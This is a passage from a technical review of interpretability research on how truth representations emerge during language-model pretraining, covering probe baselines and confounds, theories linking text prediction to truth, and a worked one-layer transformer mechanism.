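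Probes on finished models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained probes that recognised malicious prompts with more than 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The probes' accuracy fell to between 8% and 37% on the harmless "bread" versions of the prompts, because they still labelled most of them malicious.

A probe can mislead even when it uses only the final token's activation, because attention with random weights still carries information forward from earlier tokens. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and trained a probe at the last token to identify that sentence. In an untrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The alteration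 was four times the size of a typical activation, so ordinary words would have a weaker effect on the last token.

Truth datasets can avoid much of this if true and false statements use the same words equally often. Truth probes did little or no better than chance on untrained Pythia and on the untrained Llama model in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Pace and colleagues also ran a truth probe on city statements as a comparison, and its AUC rose during pretraining instead of starting near its maximum. They were cautious about this because the rise came early and they had no separate test set for truth.

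Garg measured how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used. The classifiers used only the words and short strings of letters in each statement, with no language model involved. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
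| Spanish translations | 0.65 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 |

The number comparisons are easy because a statement that begins with a high number and contains "larger" is usually true. An early rise on those statements alone would be almost no evidence that the model separates true from false. The low CounterFact score is only partly reassuring about the Pythia curve, because each Pythia input contained several statements and weak word cues could add up across them.

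### Easier contrasts become separable sooner

Training can also make word cues easier for a probe to use. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, tracked this in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model across 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000. The study concerns moral content and uses pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. The probe's input is the average activation over all the tokens in a sentence.

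The simplest moral pairs differ by one word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A harder set keeps the main action the same and changes its context. For example, lying to one's parents to "protect" a brother becomes lying to "humiliate" him. The study also includes pairs that differ in sentiment or grammar, for comparison. It defines the onset as the first checkpoint where mean accuracy across all 16 layers reaches 70%.

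| Contrast | Accuracy from word counts | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Moral meaning from several words | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The onsets follow the order of the word-count scores exactly. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, differences in how easy the datasets are could therefore produce this pattern even if the model doesn't learn moral words first and moral meaning later.

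A stricter test gives better evidence by training the probe on three of the harder set's four sentence types and testing it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the telling words. At the end of the model's training, this probe scored 0.848 and a word-count classifier scored 0.598. In the early checkpoints, the probe started near chance, passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. The model evidently comes to encode context-dependent moral meaning, but changing the test moves the apparent onset from step 5,000 to step 3,000.

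Truth probably resembles the harder moral contrast more than the easier one. No single word in "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false, so the model has to combine the city with the country. This is a reason to expect truth to become separable later than morally loaded words, but we can't use it to predict when.

### Accuracy can reach its ceiling while the activations keep changing

On the single-word moral pairs, accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and was still only 95% at step 36,000, so it had almost no room to show further improvement. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the test activations and measured how much it took to make the probe fail. This "fragility" measure, or critical noise, for layer ℓ is

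σ*_ℓ = min { σ ∈ S : A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6 }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here h_ℓ is the layer's activations, f_ℓ is a probe trained without noise, and A is its accuracy. The noise ε adds a separate random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each activation value. S is the list of noise levels to try: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The critical noise is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 60%, so a low value means a fragile representation. If accuracy doesn't fall below 60% at any level, the layer gets the maximum value of 100.

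Critical noise, averaged over the layers, fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. The representation seemed to become much more fragile while accuracy stayed flat.

Most of this apparent change came from the size of the activations. Suppose a probe scores true statements 1 and false ones −1, with a cut-off at 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would flip about 16% of the labels. If training doubled every activation, the scores would be 2 and −2, and the same noise would flip only about 2%, even though the classes would be no better separated relative to the size of the activations.

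The correction divides each layer's activations by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) before the probe is retrained and noise is added. With this correction, critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The correction also shrank the difference between layers. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones before the correction, and about twice as much after it.

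Reblitz-Richardson recommends the corrected measure for comparing layers and the raw measure for comparisons within a layer. But for comparing checkpoints, the corrected measure is safer even within a layer, because the size of the layer's activations can change during training. The study's results support this, since the correction removed the decline over time as well as most of the difference between layers.

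The best evidence that fragility can show differences that accuracy does not comes from a separate experiment. Reblitz-Richardson briefly trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on moral tales, on repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three copies. After correction for activation size, critical noise was 1.37 for the declarations and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tales and the declarations ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

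Using a harder dataset is often a simpler way to avoid a ceiling effect. On the Wikidata statements that Wu and Wei used, the AUC never rose above 0.93, which left room to see the late improvement in Olmo 3.

### The choice of layer and a fresh probe at each checkpoint

Researchers often report the score of the best layer at each checkpoint, which tends to be inflated by luck. In one test, Reblitz-Richardson split the simple moral pairs into six topics, with 16 test sentences for each, and reported the best of the 16 layers. The untrained model scored between 62.5% and 75%, depending on the topic. Chance alone could explain these scores, since the best of 16 independent probes guessing at random on 16 sentences would average about 72%.

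Fixing one layer for every checkpoint avoids this bias but can introduce another. If early checkpoints separate the classes better at a different layer, a layer chosen for its performance in the finished model will make the onset look too late. Pace and colleagues used layer 15 throughout because it detected harm best in the finished chat model, and they used it for their truth curve as well.

The data used to choose the layer also matter. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies truth probes to fine-tuned models and chooses layers by their scores on the probe's own training data. As a check, it retrains the probe on three of four topics and tests it on the fourth.

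If researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint, a smooth AUC curve can hide a change in what the probes detect, because each probe uses whatever direction works best at that point in training. For example, early probes might separate familiar from unfamiliar statements while later ones separate true from false. If both kinds of probe worked equally well on the test, the AUC wouldn't change.

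van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that the directions probes use can keep moving after scores settle. They trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, on these small Pythia models. On most tasks, scores stopped improving by about step 10,000. They also measured the angle between the parts of activation space that the probes used at successive checkpoints, where 0° means the same part and 90° means unrelated ones. The angle was still around 20° at the end of training. Some of that could come from the probes being slightly different each time, even if the model had barely changed.

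### Small test sets and single runs

A curve based on few test statements will fluctuate even if the model doesn't change, which may explain the late dip in Pythia's truth curve. For a probe whose true AUC is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.045 with 50 true and 50 false statements, and about 0.014 with 500 of each. Some fluctuations are real, though, since Wen and colleagues found large reversals in how models judge surprising claims.

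Small samples also affect the measured onset. For the harder moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with four random seeds, which divided the sentences differently between training and test sets. Two seeds put the onset at step 4,000 and the other two at step 7,000. The model and checkpoints were the same, so this difference of about 6 billion training tokens came entirely from the measurement.

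The score of a probe trained on shuffled labels also varies. Pace and colleagues shuffled the training labels 20 times, and the average AUC stayed at about 0.51, close to chance. But individual scores strayed further from 0.5 at later checkpoints. The researchers suggest that late activations are so well organised that random labels sometimes happen to line up with a real distinction. A single test with shuffled labels could therefore give a misleading estimate of chance performance.

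Repeating the probe can't show whether another training run would have produced the same curve. van der Wal and colleagues compared the PolyPythias runs at each model size and found mostly similar trajectories. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A single run is therefore probably typical, at least for small models and language tasks, but nobody can confirm that from the run alone.

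### A truth study that would meet these objections

A better study could start with the OLMo 2 1B early-training checkpoints. It would use matched true and false statements on several topics, each in plain and negated form, with at least several hundred statements of each label in the test set. It would report results for every layer, and if it singled out one layer, it would choose that layer using statements outside the test set.

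The study should run the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on untrained copies of the model. This would rule out cues that any network of this design passes on from the input and show how much picking the best layer inflates the score. One untrained copy isn't enough, because scores can vary with the random initialisation. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, scores from two random initialisations of the same model differed by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115.

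A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that appear in a statement, should be trained and tested on the same statements as the probe. If the probe clearly beats it, the words alone can't explain the result. An untrained model can't replace this baseline. On the single-word moral pairs, the untrained model scored 59% and the bag-of-words classifier 86%, so a probe curve could rise from 59% to 86% without beating the classifier.

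Researchers should also test the probe on topics it never trained on, which rules out topic-specific vocabulary as an explanation for its accuracy. When Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published truth probes scored 0.97.

Testing on negated statements rules out a probe that only detects probable text, but the probe's training data should also include both plain and negated statements. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, a probe trained only on plain city statements scored 0.37 on negated ones. A probe trained on both forms scored 0.99 on negated translations, a topic it had never seen. A study that trained its probe only on plain statements could therefore miss a general truth direction already present in the model.

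An onset may depend on how the statements were split into training and test sets, or on the model's initial weights or data order. Checking this requires repeating both the split and the model's pretraining with several seeds. The PolyPythias checkpoints already make it possible to compare pretraining seeds for small models.

Finally, the study should compare fresh probes, each trained at its own checkpoint, with one probe trained at a single checkpoint and applied unchanged to all the others. A fresh probe tests whether any direction separates true from false at its checkpoint, while the frozen probe tests whether one particular direction does so across checkpoints. If both work at the same checkpoints, the fresh probes probably haven't switched to a different cue. If only the fresh probes work, either the truth direction has moved or they are detecting something else, and the tests on new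 topics and negated statements can help distinguish these cases. The comparison should use AUC rather than accuracy because the typical size of activations can drift between checkpoints.

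## Why would learning to predict text separate true from false?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not that text is true. If a myth is common enough in the data, the model does better by repeating it. A truth representation must therefore help with prediction indirectly, or arise as a side effect of something that does help.

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so judging whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that models learn to recognise groups of reliable and unreliable writers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, addresses the narrower question of which answer a model prefers when its training data contain both right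 and wrong ones, and finds that this depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. All three accounts have support from models trained on artificial data, but the evidence that real training text has the structure they require is weak.

### How much it helps to know that a source is truthful

Ravfogel and colleagues call their idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that registers the claim as false can raise the probability that the page goes on to call the Earth flat.

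The benefit is calculated for a simplified world in which each text makes two statements. Each statement has a subject, such as "Churchill's nationality", and an answer, such as "British". With probability ρ, the true-text share, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from a list of A possible answers. The model's loss on the second answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the answer that came next.

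Take a model that has memorised every fact but ignores the first statement. Its best strategy is to give the correct second answer the probability α and each wrong answer the probability β, where

α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and β = (1 − ρ)/A.

Its average loss is then

L_without = −α log₂ α − (A − 1) β log₂ β.

Another model checks the first statement to find out whether the text is truthful. If it is, the model predicts the second answer with certainty and loses nothing. If it isn't, the model can only spread its probability evenly over all A answers, which costs log₂ A bits. Its average loss is

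L_with = (1 − ρ) log₂ A.

As the number of possible answers grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ρ. It appears here because a random answer from a long list is almost never right, so the second answer shows whether the text was truthful. A model that has already inferred this saves exactly that much information. The gain is smaller with a short list. With only two possible answers and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.31 bits instead of 1.

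The formula has one term for truthful texts and one for false texts. The model saves −log₂ ρ bits on each truthful text and −log₂(1 − ρ) bits on each false one.

| True-text share ρ | Average gain (bits) | Gain on a true text | Gain on a false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 10.0 |

When most training text is true, tracking truth reduces the average prediction loss only slightly. Most of that reduction comes from rare false passages, where a model that confidently expects a true statement incurs a large loss. At ρ = 0.99, the one text in a hundred that is false accounts for more than four fifths of the reduction. The benefit disappears only when every text is true. This suggests that a cleaner training set should delay the separation without preventing it, and small transformers trained on such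 data behave this way, as a later section describes.

These figures are upper limits for natural text. They assume that neighbouring statements are always both true or both false, and they cover only the tokens that complete a fact, which are a minority in ordinary prose. They also assume that the model has memorised both facts. It needs Churchill's nationality to check the first statement, and it needs the second fact to use the result in predicting how the second statement ends.

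### Do false statements cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for co-occurrence in a collection of documents where annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 documents. About 2.1% were labeled "certain-false". If these labels were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between documents than chance would predict.

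However, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the annotations in *MAVEN-FACT*, used the label "certain-false" for events that the text says did not happen, not for false statements. The text usually signals this with a cue such as "prevent" or "can not". Annotators judged this from the text alone, setting aside anything else they knew. In one example, a driver brakes but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is labeled certain-false, although the sentence may be true.

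The clustering therefore shows that events that didn't happen tend to appear together, which has several ordinary explanations. For example, an article about a cancelled concert tour will probably mention more than one concert that never took place. Some of the clustering may also come from the annotation rules. Under one rule, if an event did not happen, annotators had to give the same label to the events listed as its preconditions. This spreads negative labels within a document, and its contribution to the doubling is unknown.

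The source of the documents is another problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, about a third of them on military conflicts. Few Wikipedia pages are likely to be full of false claims, since editors try to remove them. A proper test would take pages of varying reliability from a real training set and check their individual claims against outside evidence.

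Even if the labels did measure falsehood, the correlation would be too weak to help much. Seeing one certain-false event roughly doubles the probability that another event in the document is certain-false, from 2.1% to 4.3%. These rates imply that one event carries about 0.0003 bits of information about another. If all events in a document shared the same label, it would carry about 0.15 bits, some 500 times more. A long document offers more than one clue, and clustering may be much stronger on conspiracy sites than on Wikipedia. Still, the hypothesis requires a correlation that is not only significant but also strong enough to compete with everything else a model can learn to improve its predictions.

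### How a finished model reacts to false context

If models learn that false statements tend to appear together, false statements in a prompt should make them less likely to complete the next statement correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B, a fully trained model from Meta, using CounterFact statements about which language a person speaks. They placed either true or false statements before each test sentence and measured the probability of the correct final word. The correct word was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones.

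The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations. False statements are also surprising, and a model might learn from all kinds of text to be less confident after its recent predictions have failed. It could do this without representing truth. One way to tell the difference would be to put obscure but true statements before the test sentence. If they lowered the probability of the right answer as much as false ones do, surprise would be enough to explain the drop. The experiment also covers only one kind of fact, with 128 sets of preceding sentences.

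Ravfogel and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect. A linear probe could separate true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. At layer 11, they added three times the difference of means to the model's activations. This steering vector tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements.

The steering result is better evidence than the probability drop alone, because it links the drop to a direction that separates true from false. It suggests that false context lowers the probability of the right answer partly by moving activations along this direction. But a direction computed from statements about languages might partly encode whether a person and a language are associated, so repeating the test with a direction computed from unrelated facts would be useful.

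### Reliable and unreliable writers

Joshi and colleagues start from the fact that a training set contains text by many different writers. A model can predict a passage better if it can infer who might have written it. Reliable writers may share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If so, the model can group them into what Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona and use it to predict what these writers would say on other subjects.

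Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify this idea. The main difference is the clues available to the model. In their simplified world, the wording contains no hint of reliability, so the model has to compare the first statement with what it has memorised. A model can also recognise a persona by its style, without knowing whether anything in the passage is true.

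Style alone can't explain why probes succeed on Marks and Tegmark's city statements, because the true and false sentences have the same form. The persona account can cover such cases only if the model also connects reliable writers with particular facts, which Joshi and colleagues explicitly allow for.

Joshi and colleagues tested the account on Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Using questions from TruthfulQA, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activations, before it began to answer, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, somewhat better than guessing. They suggest that the model infers a persona from the question's style or from a false assumption in it. However, the probe might instead be detecting which questions are difficult. It did better than chance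 within five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone, but questions on the same topic can still differ in difficulty.

Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that required unrelated knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers that people judged truthful.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA | Misconceptions from another benchmark |
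|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Fine-tuning on a myth about blood types can't teach a model about climate, so something more general must have changed. The drop after training on ordinary trivia also shows that the improvement didn't come from practice at answering questions. But a model could raise its TruthfulQA score by learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On the other benchmark, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by 23 points, so the evidence is clearer for a general switch towards falsehood than for one towards truth.

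In the experiment most relevant to pretraining, Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on arithmetic equations. Each equation began with its writer's name. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers arbitrarily chose one as true. For example, the true meaning might be addition and the false one subtraction. In one version of the data, two writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for all operators, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of writers was generally reliable.

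They then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model would give the true answer, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better and gave less erratic results when the model's training data contained a reliable group. They also tested the model on writers whose use of one operator was not in its training data. With a reliable group in the data, the model predicted that a writer who had been truthful about the other operators would be truthful about this one too. Without such a group, it sometimes predicted that the most truthful writer would be wrong, apparently because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that operator.

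This is good evidence that a general separation can depend on how reliability is distributed across sources. But the writer's name was a single token at the start of each equation, and in real text a model has to infer the source from much weaker clues. Also, if Joshi and colleagues had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the training data would have had the same structure and the model would have learned to separate the same two groups.

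### When errors follow a rule

False answers are random in the simplified world of Ravfogel and colleagues, but they follow a consistent alternative system in the arithmetic experiment. Krestnikov's experiments show why this difference matters. They are only indirect evidence about truth representations, because they test which answers models prefer and do not probe activations.

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition, the errors were random. In the other, they followed a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The measure was the share of probability on the correct solution:

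share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible errors].

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The table gives the results, and its second column includes only problems where the correct and incorrect solutions had the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
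| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The largest model in this group modestly favored the correct solution when errors were random but had no preference when they followed a rule. The small models spread some of their probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favored errors. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions to similar problems scored just 64%.

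The pattern held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 54% to 57% when the errors were random and 49% to 51% when they followed one false rule. On Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", small models also showed no preference for the original text.

Many studies compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which can make a model appear to favor correct answers. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and divides the rest equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution won 87% of such comparisons but received 59% of the probability.

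This problem undermined Krestnikov's original explanation, that models prefer truth because a consistent system takes less information to store than a collection of unrelated errors. In one test, increasing the number of false rules from one to two made it harder to predict which wrong answer would appear. The correct answer's success in paired comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that these experiments demonstrate a compression mechanism.

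The important factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error. In another experiment, each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit in the problem determined which. Models could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. Krestnikov doesn't interpret this as a preference for falsehood, because the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The models may simply have become less confident in the correct answer.

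A consistent false rule doesn't always remove the model's preference for the correct solution. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

The frequency of errors also matters. When solutions based on a false rule made up 60% of the data, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When they made up 80%, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less influence. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the solutions.

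A model with no preference between two answers may still represent the difference between them. Krestnikov scored each solution given only the problem, with no clue about which kind of solution would follow. If an earlier statement provides that clue, the entropy argument applies to coherent errors too. When each question has one right answer and one fixed wrong answer, knowing whether the text is truthful determines the answer, and the gain is exactly H₂(ρ). Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model learned to separate two consistent systems when the text identified the writer.

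These results suggest that learning to predict text can lead a model to separate sources or systems of claims even if it does not favor the true one. When errors are random, the correct answer stands out because it is the only one that recurs. A widespread and consistent myth also recurs, so a model could represent it in the same way as an accepted fact. Truth probes would then measure something closer to what reliable-sounding or majority sources say, which fits the definition of truth that Ravfogel and colleagues adopted.

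### Where the accounts predict different timing

Under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, a model must be able to recall a fact before it can recognise a false version of it. The model should therefore separate true from false only after it learns to recall the facts involved, and later for rare facts than for common ones. The delay should also be longer when false text is scarce, because the distinction then helps it predict text less often.

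Personas based on style could form earlier, since a model can learn to tell an encyclopedia from a conspiracy forum before it can recall the claims in either. A probe on whole passages might then separate reliable from unreliable sources very early in training. The same probe should fail on plain statements with matched wording until the model has learned which claims each kind of source makes. Personas based on shared beliefs would need this knowledge to form, so they should appear much closer to the time the co-occurrence hypothesis predicts.

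Krestnikov's results suggest a different course, though they concern preferences and Krestnikov makes no prediction about truth representations. If errors are random, a preference for correct answers should grow as the model learns the correct rule, with no further delay, because the errors remain unpredictable throughout training. If the errors follow a pattern that takes longer to learn, the preference could shrink once the model learns it. The published learning curves can't be used to test this because they are based on the misleading paired comparisons and begin late in training.

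The Pythia measurements don't distinguish between these accounts either, because recall and probe AUC began to rise in the same interval and the true and false contexts had the same style. A more informative test would use passages in which style and truth vary independently, including false claims in encyclopedic prose and true ones in the style of a conspiracy forum. If probes on early checkpoints separated the passages by style first, and by truth only after the model could recall the facts, style-based personas might provide the initial signal and fact-checking against memory might develop later. To test the role of coherent errors, researchers could train two matched models, one on random falsehoods and one on rule-based falsehoods, and probe both throughout training. If the entropy argument is right, both models will learn to separate true from false contexts, even if only the one trained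 on random errors comes to prefer correct answers.

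## How does the separation form, step by step, in a small transformer?

Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer transformer small enough that they could read its weights directly. In this model, each subject adds its stored answer to the activation, and the answer in the text subtracts itself. If the two answers agree, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. Layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard length, then turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. Less restricted models trained on the same kind of data learned to recall the facts first, and began to separate true from false much later and quite suddenly. Large models probably separate them by a different mechanism, since Pythia-6.9B shows no sign that normalisation creates the separation.

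### The model

The training texts come from the simplified world of the previous section. Each has four tokens: a subject x, its answer y, a second subject x′ and a second answer y′. The correct answer for x is g(x). A share ρ of the texts are true, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", and the rest have random answers, such as "France Rome Japan Oslo".

The simplest version has 20 subjects and 20 answers, and each activation is a list of 83 numbers in three parts. The input part has one number for each of the 40 tokens and marks what the model has read. The position part has three numbers, one for each position from which the model predicts. The output part holds each token's score for coming next. Let e_France be the vector with a 1 at France's place in the input part and 0 everywhere else. Similarly, u_Paris has its 1 at Paris's place in the output part, and p₂ has its 1 at the second place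 in the position part.

At position t, after reading tokens z₁ to z_t, the model computes

v = e(z_t) + p_t + (1/t) · Σ W(e(z_s) + p_s), summed over s = 1 to t,

and divides v by its length. The value matrix W determines what each token contributes when attention carries its information forward. Attention is fixed in this version and gives every token so far the same weight, so W is the only thing the model learns.

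Dividing by the length is a simple form of layer normalisation. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, which Ravfogel and colleagues use in their larger experiments, as rescaling each vector so that it lies on a sphere of fixed radius. Standard LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average of the vector's numbers. Both remove the vector's original length, but that length affects how large each component is afterwards.

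### What the value matrix learns

Ravfogel and colleagues started W at zero, trained it with ρ = 0.8 on batches of 16 texts, and inspected it after 20, 100 and 500 steps. W developed a few clear blocks, each of which applies one rule to all subjects, all answers or all positions.

| When it forms | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A subject adds its correct answer to the output part | France adds Paris |
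| Early | A position raises the scores of all answers or all subjects, whichever come next | After a subject, all answers gain |
| Later | A subject subtracts itself from the input part | France subtracts France |
| Later | An answer subtracts itself from the output part | Paris subtracts Paris |
| Last | An answer adds its subject to the input part | Paris adds France |

For subjects and answers, the rules are

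W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y,

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct answer is y, and all four coefficients are positive. The β₁ term is the recall block. It is the only one of the four that a model needs in order to complete "France" with "Paris".

### A worked example

Suppose all the coefficients equal 1 and the model has just read the first answer. Attention averages over two tokens, so each token's contribution has a weight of one half. The two contributions cancel.

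For the true pair "France Paris", the tokens contribute

(−e_France + u_Paris) + (e_France − u_Paris) = 0.

Only e_Paris + p₂ remains, and its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2.

For the false pair "France Rome", they contribute

(−e_France + u_Paris) + (e_Italy − u_Rome),

and nothing cancels. Each of the four terms has a weight of one half and adds a quarter to the squared length, which comes to 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3.

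Before normalisation, the p₂ component is 1 in both cases. Dividing by the vector's length makes it 1/√2 = 0.707 for the true pair and 1/√3 = 0.577 for the false one. The same is true for every subject, so a probe that reads only this component, with a cut-off at 0.642, labels every pair correctly. The truth direction in this model is the marker for the second position, which contains no information about any fact until normalisation rescales it.

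The example leaves a margin of 0.065 on each side of the cut-off. The paper's formula gives 0.149 because its vector lengths omit the attention weight of one half. This mistake changes the size of the margin but not the conclusion.

The same arithmetic shows what each block adds. In the next table, the coefficients go from 0 to 1 in the order the blocks formed.

| Blocks in place | Squared length, true | Squared length, false | p₂ after normalisation, true | p₂ after normalisation, false |
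|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Recall | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Recall, and both tokens subtract themselves | 2.25 | 2.75 | 0.667 | 0.603 |
| All four | 2 | 3 | 0.707 | 0.577 |

Recall alone doesn't separate true from false, because France adds Paris to the output part whichever answer follows. The separation begins when the model starts to subtract the observed answer, and the difference in squared length doubles when the last block forms. In general, the squared lengths differ by (α₁α₂ + β₁β₂)/2. Each product combines a contribution from the subject with one from the answer, so the difference is zero until the model has learned both.

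### Why a probe fails without normalisation

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that if W has the block structure above and the model normalises its activations, a linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the answer token whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ isn't zero. It also shows that no linear probe can separate them without normalisation.

Before normalisation, a linear probe can't separate all the true pairs from the false ones, because each activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the answer. For example, swapping the answers in the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" gives the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". The two true activations add up to the same vector as the two false ones, so a linear probe must give both sets the same total score. It therefore can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

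The argument holds for any values in W, as long as the contributions add up separately. To detect a mismatch, a model has to combine the subject and the answer in some way other than addition. This model can do that only by dividing by the length. A larger transformer has other ways, such as the feed-forward network in each layer.

### How the model uses the difference

Information about whether a text is true becomes useful one token later, at the second subject, where the model predicts the second answer. Theorem 1 covers this position, assuming the same block structure, two different subjects, and a first answer that isn't also the correct answer to the second subject. Under these assumptions, the correct second answer scores higher than every alternative after a true pair, but only ties for the highest score after a false one.

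With all four coefficients equal to 1 and the position block omitted for simplicity, the vector has a squared length of 14/9 (about 1.56) after "France Paris Japan" and 2 after "France Rome Japan". After normalisation, Tokyo scores 0.267 in the true context and every other token scores 0. In the false context, Tokyo and Paris both score 0.236. Paris still has a positive score because the France token contributes to it and the Rome token does not cancel that contribution.

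The model multiplies these scores by the square root of the number of dimensions, here √83, before turning them into probabilities. That gives Tokyo 23% after the true pair and 16% after the false one. The drop is in the right direction but too small, because answers in false texts are random and the best possible prediction would give each of the 20 answers 5%.

The probe and the model's confidence therefore both depend on the vector's length before normalisation. A shorter vector has larger components after normalisation, which makes the position marker easier to read and the prediction more confident.

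### Why training produces these blocks

Theorem 3 explains how the blocks form in a version of the model without position vectors and with a large number of subjects, N. It follows W through three updates, starting from W = 0, with a very large step size of N/ρ.

1. The first update reduces the error in predicting the first answer from the first subject. It creates the recall block.
2. The second update reduces the same error again. Normalisation fixes the total length, so Paris can gain a larger share either by growing or by having the other components shrink. The update does both, strengthening Paris and starting to subtract France.
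3. The third update reduces the error in predicting the second answer. By now, the activation also contains leftovers from the first pair, namely a negative France and a positive Paris. They take up length that could go to Tokyo. The update removes some of them by teaching the token Paris to write their opposites, adding France and subtracting Paris.

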